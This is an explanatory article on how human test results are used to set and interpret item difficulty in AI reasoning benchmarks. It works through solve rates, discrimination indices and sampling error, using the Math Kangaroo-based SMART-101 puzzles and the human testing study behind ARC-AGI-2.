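# Setting the difficulty of AI reasoning benchmarks from human test results

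## What it means for a test problem to be hard

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems, called *items*, that researchers use to compare AI systems on tasks such as arithmetic, logic and spatial puzzles. The researchers run a system on every item, check its answers against a key, and usually report the share it got right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task plus a metric, which together stand for some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is whether that answer exactly matches the key.

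Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 38.2% took items from human exams or other existing sources, and 32.4% compared the machine's result with a human one. Much of what researchers believe about machine reasoning therefore relies on how people did on the same problems, or on how someone expected them to do.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that domain experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In the data from *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (Cherian, Peng and colleagues, 2024), fourth-graders average 70.1% on their grade's test in Math Kangaroo, the US branch of an international multiple-choice contest for schoolchildren. An AI system that scored 70% on both tests would match the human average on each,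 but the two results would have almost nothing else in common.

The mix of items matters too, even for comparing two machines. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write the score as an average over the items' difficulties:

score = (1/n) × [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)]

Here n is the number of items, z is the difficulty of an item, and s(z) is the system's expected performance on items that hard. An invented case shows what follows. Models A and B both solve 95% of easy items, but A solves 60% of hard ones and B only 20%. On a benchmark of 90 easy items and 10 hard ones, A scores 91.5% and B 87.5%, which looks like a near tie. Swap the proportions and A scores 63.5% to B's 27.5%. Neither model has changed. (It would also be a mistake to say from the second result that A is "more than twice as able". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook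 chapter on measurement, makes the point that accuracy is a perfectly good count of correct answers, but that without a fitted model it supports only a ranking of ability.)

Sun and colleagues checked 25 popular benchmarks and found that in 10 of them the items were, on average, at least a tenth of the difficulty scale away from an even spread. An uneven spread is fine if the designers intended it, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell which part of the scale produced it.

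### Hard for whom

An item's difficulty depends on the group of test-takers it is measured on, called the *reference population*. Math Kangaroo is a clear example because children in two adjoining grades sit the same paper. Over the 2020–2024 contests, first-graders averaged 58.8% and second-graders 67.6% on identical questions. Third- and fourth-graders, who share another paper, averaged 62.3% and 70.1%. In grades 11 and 12, the gap was less than a point. Each average gives the paper's difficulty for one grade, and neither grade's figure is the paper's true difficulty.

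Professional testers measure an item's difficulty relative to the students who take it. *Automated item evaluation* (2026), a study of school test items, reports every item's figures relative to its own subject and grade, so a low solve rate on a third-grade English item means that third-graders find it hard. An item that half of third-graders solve and an item that half of eighth-graders solve would have the same solve rate, even though they aren't equally hard.

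The same holds when the test-takers are machines. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analysed answers from 72 models released after June 2024 to MMLU-Pro, which was designed to be harder than MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam across many subjects. A substantial proportion of the MMLU-Pro items were very easy for those models. The paper warns against comparing these difficulty values with the ones it computed for MMLU, because those came from a different and older set of models.

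A comparison with "humans" means little unless it specifies which humans. Romero and colleagues criticize comparisons with a human average because the average reflects both how hard the problems are and who took the test. They add that the test-takers are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers.

### Solve rate and discrimination

Researchers in *psychometrics*, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, have studied the difficulty of test problems for over a century. Their data take the same form as a benchmark's. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) describe a table with test-takers in the rows and items in the columns, where each cell records whether that test-taker got that item right. Benchmark users mostly read along the rows to see how well each model did. The two simplest psychometric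 measures come from reading down a column.

The *solve rate* is the share of attempts at an item that are correct:

p = correct answers ÷ attempts

The *discrimination index* shows whether an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. One ranks everybody by total score, takes the top fifth and the bottom fifth, and subtracts:

D = p(top fifth) − p(bottom fifth)

Suppose 100 children attempt an item and 64 solve it, including 18 of the 20 highest scorers on the whole test and 8 of the 20 lowest.

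| Group | Children | Solved the item | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 60 | 38 | 0.63 |
| Bottom fifth | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| All | 100 | 64 | 0.64 |

The solve rate is 0.64 and the discrimination index is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Both are rough estimates. By the usual formula for sampling error, another 100 similar children could easily have a solve rate from about 0.55 to 0.73. The discrimination index is based on only 40 children, so its range is wider, roughly 0.25 to 0.75.

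D can run from −1 to 1. *Difficulty and Discrimination*, a University of Florida teaching module, recommends a value of at least 0.20. Even a good item can barely reach that if nearly everyone solves it. If 95 of the 100 children succeed, D is at most 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25, which requires all five failures to be in the bottom fifth. A negative D means the weaker children did better than the stronger ones, often because of a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question.

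Faulty test items can substantially change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of GSM8K's items contain errors, including one where the marking accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". After researchers used psychometric checks to find the faulty items and removed them, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth of eleven models to second.

Using fifths is a convention. Cherian and colleagues use them for the Math Kangaroo data, while the University of Florida's *Summary of Item Analysis Procedures* also allows thirds, halves, or the top and bottom 27%. Other researchers don't group test takers and instead correlate success on the item with the score on the remaining items. These methods give different values for the same answers, so readers need to know which one was used to interpret a discrimination value.

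Many textbooks and papers call the solve rate the "difficulty index" or simply the "difficulty", even though it goes up as items get easier. Nine in ten people solve an item with a difficulty index of 0.90. The Florida summary includes a caution about this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* defines a difficulty index on which larger values mean easier items, but a figure caption a few lines away describes higher values as harder. Sun and colleagues' z increases as items get harder. Because the direction varies, the only safe habit is to check it every time.

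### Where a difficulty value comes from

The difficulty a paper gives for an item comes from one of three sources: the judgement of whoever wrote or reviewed the item, the measured solve rate of some group, or a statistical model fitted to a group's answers. Papers don't always report which source they used, and the three are not equally trustworthy.

The easiest way to rate a problem's difficulty is to rely on judgement. Problem-setters for the Math Kangaroo contest make each problem worth 3, 4 or 5 points according to how hard they think it is for the grade. SMART-101, a benchmark that generates variations on 101 first- and second-grade puzzles from the contest, relies on this kind of professional judgement when it treats the puzzles' difficulty as known.

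The evidence suggests that experts judge the difficulty of mathematics problems fairly well. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compared experts' labels of easy, medium and hard with real results on word problems from NAEP, the US national school assessment, and found that items with easier labels had higher solve rates across the grades. Experts do worse in other subjects. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) found only a weak correlation between experts' difficulty ratings and students' results on multiple-choice questions for Portuguese.

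In an older study, *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar asked four professional test developers, with between 3 and 20 years' experience, to predict how students had done on items from a test of written English. During seven three-hour training sessions, they could compare their predictions with the real figures. In the early sessions, their pooled ratings correlated with the measured difficulties at less than 0.50. Bejar wanted a correlation near 0.80, roughly the agreement between two separate measurements of the same items, and concluded after all the training that ratings could not replace trying items out on students. By the end, the four agreed very closely with one another (reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.91), partly because they were working from the same table of past averages. Agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that they are right about the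 students.

Bejar thought the difficulty of mathematics items would be easier to judge because it depends largely on the operation an item requires. That seems right for an arithmetic problem, but less obviously so for a contest puzzle, where the calculation may be trivial and the hard part is seeing what the picture shows.

A difficulty label can also be weaker evidence than a judgement. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes an automatic system that produced 9,074 school test items, each labelled with the difficulty the generator had been told to aim for. An automatic evaluator passed 96.5% of the "easy" fill-in-the-gap items and 95.4% of the "hard" ones. According to the paper, these pass rates don't show which items students would find harder, because no students had answered them.

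Measured solve rates fix that problem, but they require people to take the test. They can contradict the setters' judgement, as when only a quarter of children solve a problem that the setters considered easy and made worth 3 points. Solve rates also depend on who is in the sample. *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* (Hambleton and Jones, 1993) calls this dependence the main shortcoming of such statistics, which are most useful when the sample resembles the people the test is for. The usual remedy is to fit a model, most often from item response theory (IRT), that estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together, so that a weak group does not by itself make an item look hard.

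### Two uses of human answers

Benchmark designers want difficulty values for two purposes that are easy to confuse. They may want to choose items of a certain difficulty before testing any machine on them, or to interpret a machine's score afterwards.

Choosing test items is the older use of difficulty measurements, and test-makers have working rules for it. In *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026), the preferred items have solve rates between 0.3 and 0.9. The developers of a physics test, in *Assessing physics quantitative literacy development in algebra-based physics* (2025), dropped an item that most of their experts thought too hard and that fewer than 20% of students had solved. The right solve rate depends on the test's purpose. For an exam with a single pass mark and free-response questions, the accepted rule, given by Lord (1953) in *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty*,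 is to use items that half of the *borderline* candidates would solve. He adds that people often misread this rule and think an exam to select the best 10% of applicants should use items that 10% of all applicants solve, which measures difficulty on the wrong population. Tests for AI systems are usually meant to cover a range of difficulty, and Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, ask for tasks that vary in difficulty for humans, including some that people find easy and machines find hard.

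To interpret a machine's score, Burnell and colleagues propose giving people the same tasks under the same conditions, then reporting the percentage of people the machine outperforms. They suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The percentage would change with a different sample. On the Math Kangaroo paper for grades 1 and 2, for example, a machine that scored 63% would beat the average first-grader but not the average second-grader. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the habit of calling a model "superhuman" because it beats average human accuracy. That label also depends on which people were included in the average.

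Mistakes also matter more when interpreting scores than when choosing items. A designer who misjudges an item while choosing ends up with one item that is a little too easy, and later results will probably reveal the mistake. Using the wrong human sample to interpret scores directly distorts the main conclusion.

NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, tells test developers to try items out on subjects similar to the intended participants. A designer who uses children's solve rates to select puzzles for an AI system departs from that advice. The puzzles may still be well spread in difficulty for the AI system, but the children's answers alone can't show that.

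## Borrowing problems from a professionally designed children's contest

SMART-101 takes its difficulty levels from a test for people. Cherian, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Deep Neural Networks SMARTer than Second Graders?*, took 101 puzzles for children aged 6 to 8 from the Math Kangaroo papers of 2012 to 2021. Each puzzle has a question, five possible answers and usually a picture. A child might have to count stars, trace a path or work out which stick lies in the middle of a pile, and many puzzles need more than one skill. The neural networks they wanted to train needed far more than 101 examples, so the researchers wrote a program for every puzzle that produces new versions with other pictures, numbers and wording. The public release, MERL's *SMART-101*, has 2,000 versions of each, about 200,000 in all. (MERL is a research laboratory of Mitsubishi Electric.)

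The researchers chose Math Kangaroo over puzzle books and IQ tests partly because it sorts its problems by difficulty, but mostly because enough children take it to provide reliable figures on their performance. They describe SMART-101 as the first such varied set of puzzles "with a psychometric control on their difficulty levels against human performance". In a footnote, they explain that this assumes professionals designed the puzzles for a specific audience.

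"Psychometric control" would normally mean that somebody tried the items on people and kept the ones with suitable results. Here it mostly means trust in the contest's problem-setters, and that trust covers four separate claims:

- Children of the intended age can solve the puzzles.
- More children solve the puzzles that the setters thought easier.
- The generated versions are about as hard as the originals.
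- Puzzles that are harder for children are also harder for machines.

Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false. Testing the claim about machines requires machine results, and those in the SMART-101 paper correlate only weakly with the children's results. The other claims are about children, and their credibility depends partly on how the contest works.

### How Math Kangaroo sets its papers

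The contest started in France in 1991 and has run in the United States every year since 1998. Cherian and colleagues report in their later study of complete contest papers that each paper covers two grades, with 24 questions in grades 1 to 4 and 30 in the higher grades. Every question has five options, one of them correct, and the time limit is 75 minutes.

On the paper for grades 1 and 2, questions 1 to 8 are worth 3 points each. The setters consider these easy, and most take a single step. Questions 9 to 16 are worth 4 points each and need two or three steps. Questions 17 to 24 are the hardest and are worth 5 points each. Math Kangaroo USA's *Engaging Problems and Enjoyable Solutions* includes a 4-point example from 2025. Twelve pieces of fruit lie on a table. Vera takes away 2 pears, 4 apples and half the oranges, and only oranges remain. To find how many remain, a child has to see that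 the six pieces that weren't pears or apples were all oranges, and then halve that number.

The contest's national organisations together propose hundreds of problems a year. Selection committees choose 168, which fill two papers of 24 questions and four of 30. At the international meetings, a separate working group handles each age level. Gennow and Wallby (2025), in *25 år med Kängurutävlingen*, look back on 25 years of the Swedish contest, during which they served in the groups for the Benjamin and Ecolier levels. The chosen problems can still change. Math Kangaroo USA's *Research & Case Studies* summarizes an account by Robert Geretschläger and Lukas Donner of how reviewers modify a problem between the first proposal and the final national version. Papers for the same level can also differ in length. For example, the Swedish Junior paper in NCM's *Kängurutävlingen* (2025) has 24 problems,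 while American papers for older students have 30.

Math Kangaroo USA says the committees look for problems that fit the curriculum for the grade, have some connection to real life, are a bit challenging, and differ from ordinary textbook exercises. It does not list trial results from children. The contest is professionally designed in the sense that experienced people from many countries examine every problem closely, but they set the difficulty level by judgement.

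That judgement is also relative to one age group. Matematikksenteret (2023), the Norwegian centre for mathematics education, explains that a popular problem sometimes goes into several papers in the same year. It may be worth 3 points on the paper for older pupils and 4 or 5 on the papers for younger ones. Three points means "easy for the children taking this paper", so a benchmark designer who pools problems from several papers can't use the points as a common scale.

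### Can the intended children solve the puzzles?

For the puzzles with contest results, yes. Math Kangaroo USA gave the researchers the number of children who answered each puzzle in the 2020 and 2021 contests and the number who got it right. Cherian and colleagues report these averages for the 23 puzzles in their detailed comparison (the split into 14 and 9 follows from the averages themselves):

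| Puzzles | First-graders | Second-graders |
|---|---|---|
| One-step (14) | 80.15% | 84.68% |
| Two- or three-step (9) | 67.22% | 71.68% |
| All 23 | 75.09% | 79.59% |

Some of those correct answers were lucky. A child who picks at random has a 20% chance, and an official preparation session from Math Kangaroo encourages children to guess when unsure, because the American contest doesn't penalize wrong answers. A rough correction assumes that every child either knows the answer or picks one of the five options blindly:

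share who know the answer = (solve rate − 0.20) ÷ 0.80

This gives (0.796 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or about 74%, for second-graders on all 23 puzzles. It gives 59% for first-graders on the two- and three-step puzzles, whose uncorrected score is the lowest in the table. Even after the correction, most of the children could do these puzzles.

The SMART-101 puzzles are easier than the contest as a whole, though. On the complete papers for 2020 to 2024, first-graders averaged 16 points less and second-graders 12 points less. The years don't match exactly, but the choice of puzzles probably explains most of the gap. The researchers drew mainly on the first 16 questions of each paper, and Cherian, Peng and colleagues (2023) state in their slides for the CVPR computer-vision conference that they used only "simple" puzzles. There seems to be at least one exception. The summary in Math Kangaroo's *2021 Solutions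 Levels 1 2* describes problem 24, the last on the paper, as a puzzle about arranging toys on shelves, and one of the 101 fits that description. A designer who borrowed whole papers and relied on SMART-101's figures would get a noticeably harder test than expected.

The bigger limitation is that the 23 puzzles cover less than a quarter of the 101. Children's results for individual problems aren't available for contests before 2020, so for the puzzles from 2012 to 2019 a reader can rely on little besides the setters' judgement and the reasonable guess that these puzzles resemble the later ones.

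The human figures in the paper's main results table are slightly different again. Second-graders averaged 77.1% on the 21 puzzles that the researchers set aside for testing AI systems on unfamiliar problems, with averages from 64.5% in algebra to 90.4% in measurement. The table also gives an average of 81.1% for path-tracing, although the contest data had no puzzle of that kind. According to a footnote, some data came from a practice mode instead of the exam. Children practising may take more time or have a parent beside them, so it would be safer not to average their results with exam results.

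According to the slides, the second-grade figures come from nearly 3,000 children. If about 1,500 of them answered each year's questions, the sampling error on a solve rate of 80% is only about two points either way, which is excellent by the standards of AI benchmarks. But these children may not be representative of second-graders in general. They entered a mathematics contest, or their parents entered them, and some had prepared by working through past papers, as the official session recommends. An ordinary second-grade class would presumably do worse, though the contest data can't show how much worse, so the 80% average is established only for contest entrants.

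### Does the setters' order match the children's results?

On average it does. In both grades, the one-step puzzles have a solve rate about 13 points higher than the two- and three-step puzzles.

Even with an average gap of that size, many multi-step puzzles could be easier than some one-step puzzles. Suppose that solve rates within each group have a standard deviation of 12 points (an invented but not extreme figure). A randomly chosen multi-step puzzle would then be easier than a randomly chosen one-step puzzle slightly more than one time in five.

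Austrian results show that setters can badly misjudge a single problem. In *Das Phänomen der Falle beim Känguru-Wettbewerb*, Donner and Lerchenberger (2022) examined the answers of all Austrian entrants from third grade up between 2015 and 2019 and found 64 problems with a trap. They count a wrong option as a trap if it attracted at least 40% of all answers, double the rate of blind guessing, and twice as many as the correct option.

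In one problem for grades 3 and 4, a glass weighs 400 grams when full of water and 100 grams when empty, and children had to find its weight when half full. The water in a full glass weighs 300 grams, so half of it plus the glass weighs 250 grams. Only 19.9% of the answers were correct, while 48.3% were 200 grams, which is half of 400. The setters had rated the problem as medium difficulty.

They also gave a medium rating to a problem for grades 7 and 8 about how long a guest must stay at a hotel with 350 sunny days a year to be certain of two sunny days in a row. The 15 rainy days could each separate two sunny days, which makes 31 days without a sunny pair, so the answer is 32. Almost half the answers (48.5%) were 17, which would be right if all the rain came at once. Only 13.1% were correct, fewer than random guessing would produce. The guessing correction from above breaks down here too,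 giving a negative share of children who knew the answer, because it assumes that children who don't know choose blindly. These children were reasoning instead, and most of them arrived at the same wrong option.

A problem with a solve rate below 20% can hardly have been of medium difficulty for the children who took it. But Donner and Lerchenberger were collecting traps and didn't compare every problem's points with its solve rate, so their results show that the setters sometimes misjudge a problem badly, but not how often. Their results also start at third grade, so they don't show whether traps are rarer in puzzles for six-year-olds or just as common.

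Bebras, an international computing contest for schoolchildren, also gives each problem one of three difficulty levels, with more points for harder problems. Van der Vegt (2013), writing about the Dutch contest, reports that its organisers have trouble predicting these levels too.

#### How well teachers predict solve rates

Researchers on exam standards have studied this kind of prediction closely, because many pass marks depend on it. In the Angoff method, a panel of subject experts estimates what percentage of borderline candidates, only just good enough to pass, would get each item right. Adding up the panel's average estimate for each item gives the pass mark. *The influence of performance data on awarders estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* describes a version for British vocational exams in which the judges make their first estimates alone at home and then meet to discuss them.

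Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-item science test used throughout the school district. The teachers made one set of estimates for the whole group and another for the borderline students. They were more accurate about the whole group, but not very accurate about either, even though they knew the students personally. A contest committee lacks that advantage, because it is judging for children in dozens of countries whom its members have never met.

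Ranking items is easier than putting a number on each. Impara and Plake (1997), in *Standard-Setting*, noted evidence that judges find the Angoff estimates difficult, and teachers in their research that year ranked items by difficulty very well but misjudged the percentages. This fits the evidence that school mathematics problems tend to have lower solve rates when experts label them as harder. It also suggests that the Kangaroo points are decent evidence that one block of eight questions is harder than another, but weak evidence about any single puzzle. The points don't show whether 80% or 50% of children will solve a given puzzle.

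### Do the generated versions keep the original's difficulty?

This is the least supported of the claims about children. Cherian and colleagues report no results from children on any of the generated versions, and the examples they print give reasons for doubt:

| Puzzle | Original | Generated versions |
|---|---|---|
| A bird jumps along a fence; how many seconds does it take? | Each jump takes 1 second | Each jump takes 4 seconds |
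| Where does the last house go on a map of straight and circular roads? | 12 houses, 4 roads of each kind | 6 houses with 3 roads of each kind; 30 with 6 |
| How many routes lead from one circle to another? | Exactly 4 jumps | Exactly 2 jumps; exactly 7 jumps |
| On which shelf can one of the toys not go? | 5 toys | 6 toys; 7 toys |

In the original fence puzzle, a child only has to count the jumps. In the generated version, the bird makes 14 jumps of 4 seconds each, so the child also has to work out that 14 fours make 56. An adult would barely notice the extra step, but for many six-year-olds it would be the hardest part. The map with 6 houses looks easier than the original map, and the one with 30 looks harder.

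Wording changes matter as well. The original shelf puzzle is about a ball, some blocks, a game, a puzzle and a car. One version has a sharpie, a checkbook and a sailboat, and describes their positions in clipped, ungrammatical sentences. Another puzzle asks children to decode a word from a grid, with MASK and MILK among the options. A generated version offers JST, SRI and ARF instead, so a young reader can no longer check the answer by seeing whether it's a word.

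People who generate test items for schools treat such features as the source of an item's difficulty. *Learning Progress Monitoring in Mathematics Using Item Characteristics* (Anderson, Schurig and Gebhardt, 2022) uses rules for generating basic arithmetic items in which the features that make an item harder include the number of digits and whether a sum crosses ten. Under rules like these, 4 + 3 and 8 + 7 are different items, although a program would produce both from the same template.

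In *Bebras IRT analysis*, Monga (2015) asks whether a task from the computing contest is easy, medium or hard. Contestants must work out how many different codes psychologists need to store a pupil's results on three tests, each with two possible outcomes. They can list all eight combinations, but with ten tests there would be 1,024, and they would have to find the general rule. SMART-101's programs vary quantities like the number of tests.

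The researchers checked each puzzle after generation for quality, correctness and whether it kept to the expected difficulty of the original. They also point out that their programs can produce versions of any difficulty, for instance by enlarging a 3 × 3 grid to any size. But the check again relied on expert judgement, and it is unlikely to have covered all 200,000 versions.

The uncertainty affects the comparison between children and machines directly. A network's score on a puzzle is its average over 300 generated versions, while the children's score comes from the single original. Suppose 80% of children solve the original, and half the versions are just as easy for them while the other half have a solve rate of 60%. Children would then average 70% on the versions. A network that also scored 70% would be level with them, yet it would appear to be ten points behind. (Cherian and colleagues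 acknowledge that the two sides take different tests. They also mention a difference that favours the machine: in this comparison the network had trained on nearly 1,600 versions of each puzzle, which the children had never seen.)

A designer can limit the problem by keeping the features most likely to matter constant, such as the number of steps, the size of the numbers and the vocabulary, and varying only the rest. Checking whether this works requires testing a sample of the versions on children. Detecting a drop in the success rate from 80% to 70% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 300 children on the original and another 300 on the new version, so such testing is realistic for a handful of versions per puzzle at most.

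### What to obtain before borrowing a test

Most of what a designer needs is in the organiser's files, and the organiser may be willing to share it. Math Kangaroo USA gave Cherian and colleagues both its performance statistics and permission to use the pictures. Before building on a borrowed test, it is worth asking for:

- The number of children who chose each option on each problem, and the number who left it blank, separately for each grade and year. An overall solve rate would hide a trap like the 200-gram glass.
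- The exact paper those children took, including the translation, pictures and answer options.
- The conditions: the time limit, whether anyone supervised, and whether wrong answers cost points. In Serbia, according to Stevanić, Milenković and Lužanin, in *Gender, Difficulty, and Domain*, the Kangaroo contest does penalize them, so a cautious child may skip a problem on which an American child would guess. Solve rates from the two countries aren't directly comparable.
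- Whatever the organiser knows about the entrants, such as their schools, their preparation and the balance of boys and girls. Stevanić and colleagues found that Serbian boys outscored girls and that the gap widened on harder problems, so even the mix of entrants can shift the difficulty values.

The designer should also find out where the problems have already appeared. *It's Different for Girls!*, a psychology study of primary-school children, took its Kangaroo problems from past contests so that the children wouldn't know them. But past contests are the riskier choice for AI systems that learn from text on the web. Math Kangaroo USA's *Pdf Exams Written Solutions* offers worked solutions to exams going back to 1998.

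If the organiser has no results to share, the designer has to measure difficulty from scratch, and even a small trial helps. *Developing an active-learning app to improve critical thinking* used answers from 73 Japanese undergraduates to rank 213 problems from a published book of logic puzzles by difficulty. Between 12 and 16 students answered each problem. With so few students, a measured solve rate of 50% could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from 25% to 75%. A trial of this size is enough to separate the very easy problems from the very hard ones, but not to order those in between.

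## Testing newly written problems on people

Designers who write their own problems have no existing contest results to use, so they have to recruit people and test them. Some of the best-documented tests of this kind are for the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge.

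The first version of ARC-AGI came with little data on human performance. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people tried that version's private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. These scores show that people could solve the tasks, but they give almost no information about which tasks were harder, because both people solved nearly all of them. Other researchers later tested online workers on the public tasks, but differences in pay, time limits and software made the results hard to compare. The designers ran their own study for ARC-AGI-2.

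### How the ARC-AGI-2 study worked

The designers tested people in three rounds between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in San Diego. Up to 34 volunteers at a time sat in a conference room, each working alone at a computer. Altogether, 407 people made 515 visits. Each visit lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for every task solved. Base pay alone therefore cost roughly $59,000 to $77,000.

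The volunteers came from many occupations and reported very different amounts of experience with technology, mathematics and puzzles. None of these clearly predicted how well someone did. With about 400 people, a correlation of 0.15 or more would probably have shown up, so the mix of occupations seems not to matter much. But everyone surveyed had agreed to solve puzzles for 90 minutes for money, and people who wouldn't agree to that might perform differently.

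After a short tutorial, each volunteer worked through randomly assigned tasks. About a third of the tasks had more than one test grid. The volunteers made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and got 62% right, with a median time of 2.3 minutes. An attempt counted only if the person looked at the task for more than five seconds. This cutoff removes accidental clicks, but also anyone who glanced at a task, disliked it and moved on. Those people might reasonably count as failures, so the recorded solve rates may be slightly too high.

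The number of testers per task is unclear. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a short summary by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives 1,417 tasks and an average of about 9 or 10 participants per task. But 13,405 attempts at 1,848 grids is an average of only 7.3 per grid. Dividing the same attempts by the number of tasks gives 9.5, so the summary may count a person twice when a task has two grids. Chollet and colleagues report a range of 2 to 10 people per task for the tasks they kept.

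A task stayed in the benchmark only if at least two people solved it within their first two tries. AI systems also get two tries. For a task with several test grids, solving one was enough, so by the rule as written, a two-grid task could stay even if nobody solved both.

The designers then put the tasks that most people found easy into a public training set. Three other sets of 120 tasks each are used for evaluation: a public one, a semi-private one for testing commercial models, and a private one for the final results of an annual competition. The designers measured each task's difficulty by the share of people who got it completely right, and divided the tasks so that the average solve rates of the three evaluation sets differed by at most one percentage point.

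### What the two-solver rule lets in

The rule sounds strict, but with so few testers it depends heavily on luck. Suppose that a share p of all similar people could solve a task, and that n of them try it. The designers drop the task if nobody solves it or if exactly one person does, so:

chance of keeping it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If nine people try a task that only one person in nine can solve, there is a 35% chance that nobody solves it and a 39% chance that exactly one person does. That leaves a 26% chance that at least two people solve it and it gets into the benchmark. The table gives the same calculation for other tasks and for a smaller group of testers.

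| True solve rate | Kept with 5 testers | Kept with 9 testers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 26% | 56% |
| 30% | 47% | 80% |
| 50% | 81% | 98% |

A task that 30% of people can solve fails the two-solver rule about one time in five, while some much harder tasks pass. More testers also make the rule easier to meet, since nine people are more likely than five to include two solvers. A benchmark with 2 to 10 testers per task therefore did not hold all its tasks to the same standard.

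The number of very hard tasks in the benchmark depends on how many the designers wrote. If 200 of the 1,417 candidates had a true solve rate of one in nine, about 53 would have passed. ARC Prize says the study left it with a collection of very difficult tasks that had failed the rule, so the candidates did include some very hard ones.

The rule also makes the tasks that pass look easier than they are. A task with nine testers passes only if at least two of them solve it, which means a recorded solve rate of at least 22%. Among tasks whose true solve rate is 11%, those that pass will have an average recorded rate of 26%. Testing them again on new people would bring that average back down toward 11%.

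A stricter rule requiring three solvers among nine testers would cut the chance of admitting a task that only one in nine people can solve from 26% to 7%, but it would also reject nearly half of the tasks that 30% of people can solve. A second round of testing would probably be better. Having thirty new people try each of the 360 evaluation tasks would take 10,800 attempts, or somewhat more with the extra grids, which is about as many as in the original study. The designers would then have a solve rate for every task that didn't depend on the results they used to select it.

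### How precise the solve rates are

The usual measure of sampling error is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured solve rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 60% of the testers solve an item, the precision depends on how many there were:

| Testers | Standard error | Plausible true solve rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points | 31% to 83% |
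| 100 | 5 points | 50% to 69% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 59% to 61% |

Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many people. A paid study is unlikely to recruit 10,000 testers for every item, but a large school contest such as Math Kangaroo can reach thousands.

ARC-AGI-2 had around nine testers per task, which is too few to rank tasks of similar difficulty. The small Japanese trial of logic puzzles had the same limitation. The ARC-AGI-2 data are much better for estimating the average solve rate of a set of tasks. With nine testers each, 120 tasks give 1,080 attempts, so the standard error of the average is about 1.5 percentage points, or a little more if some volunteers made many of the attempts.

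The designers matched the evaluation sets' measured averages to within one point, but the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2 points, so the true averages could easily be two or three points apart. For most purposes this is still a very good match, and a large improvement on ARC-AGI-1, whose public evaluation tasks turned out to be easier than its private ones.

Sets with the same average solve rate can still have different spreads. If every task in one set has a solve rate of 60%, and another set has half its tasks at 90% and half at 30%, the averages are equal, but a weak AI system would probably do much better on the second set. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* web page, the designers also used existing AI results to match the sets, which helps. The sets still differ in that new tasks went mainly to the private sets, while tasks that were already public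 stayed public. An AI system may have trained on the public tasks, as with past contest papers.

### Why humans score both 60% and 100%

*ARC-AGI-2*, a description of the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, reports that each evaluation task was solved by at least two people and that the average human score was 60%. Both can be true because different people solve different tasks. For example, ten people might try the same 100 tasks and each solve a different set of 60, with at least two people solving each task. The average and best individual scores would both be 60%, but the group as a whole would have solved all 100 tasks.

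A group of AI entries can also solve more tasks than any single entry. In the 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but the entries between them solved 49%. No one would have reported 49% as AI's score that year. The 100% human figure for ARC-AGI-2 is a group result like this, except that at least two people had to solve each task.

The average solve rate is less clear than the group result because it depends on which tasks are counted and how attempts are combined. Chollet and colleagues report 62% for all the test grids they tried on people, including those they later dropped. For the tasks they kept, they report 66% when they pool all attempts at test grids and 75% when they average by task. Pooling gives more weight to tasks that more people tried. For example, if both of two people solve one task and three of ten solve another, the pooled solve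 rate is 5 out of 12, or 42%, while the average of the two tasks' rates is 65%.

None of these figures is clearly comparable to an AI score, because AI systems are tested on the 120-task evaluation sets. The 66% and 75% seem to include tasks from the training set, which includes the tasks that most people found easy. The human average on an evaluation set is therefore probably below 66%.

When AI passed the human baseline depends on which figure is used. The website There's An AI For That, which collects model scores, lists the developers' ARC-AGI-2 results with their dates. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest competition results.

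| Human baseline | Value | AI score above it | Passed no later than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average given by Epoch AI | 60% | Claude Opus 4.6, 69.2% | 5 February 2026 |
| All attempts pooled | 66% | Claude Opus 4.6, 69.2% | 5 February 2026 |
| Average by task | 75% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.1% | 19 February 2026 |
| Two solvers for every task | 100% | None among these results | Not passed |

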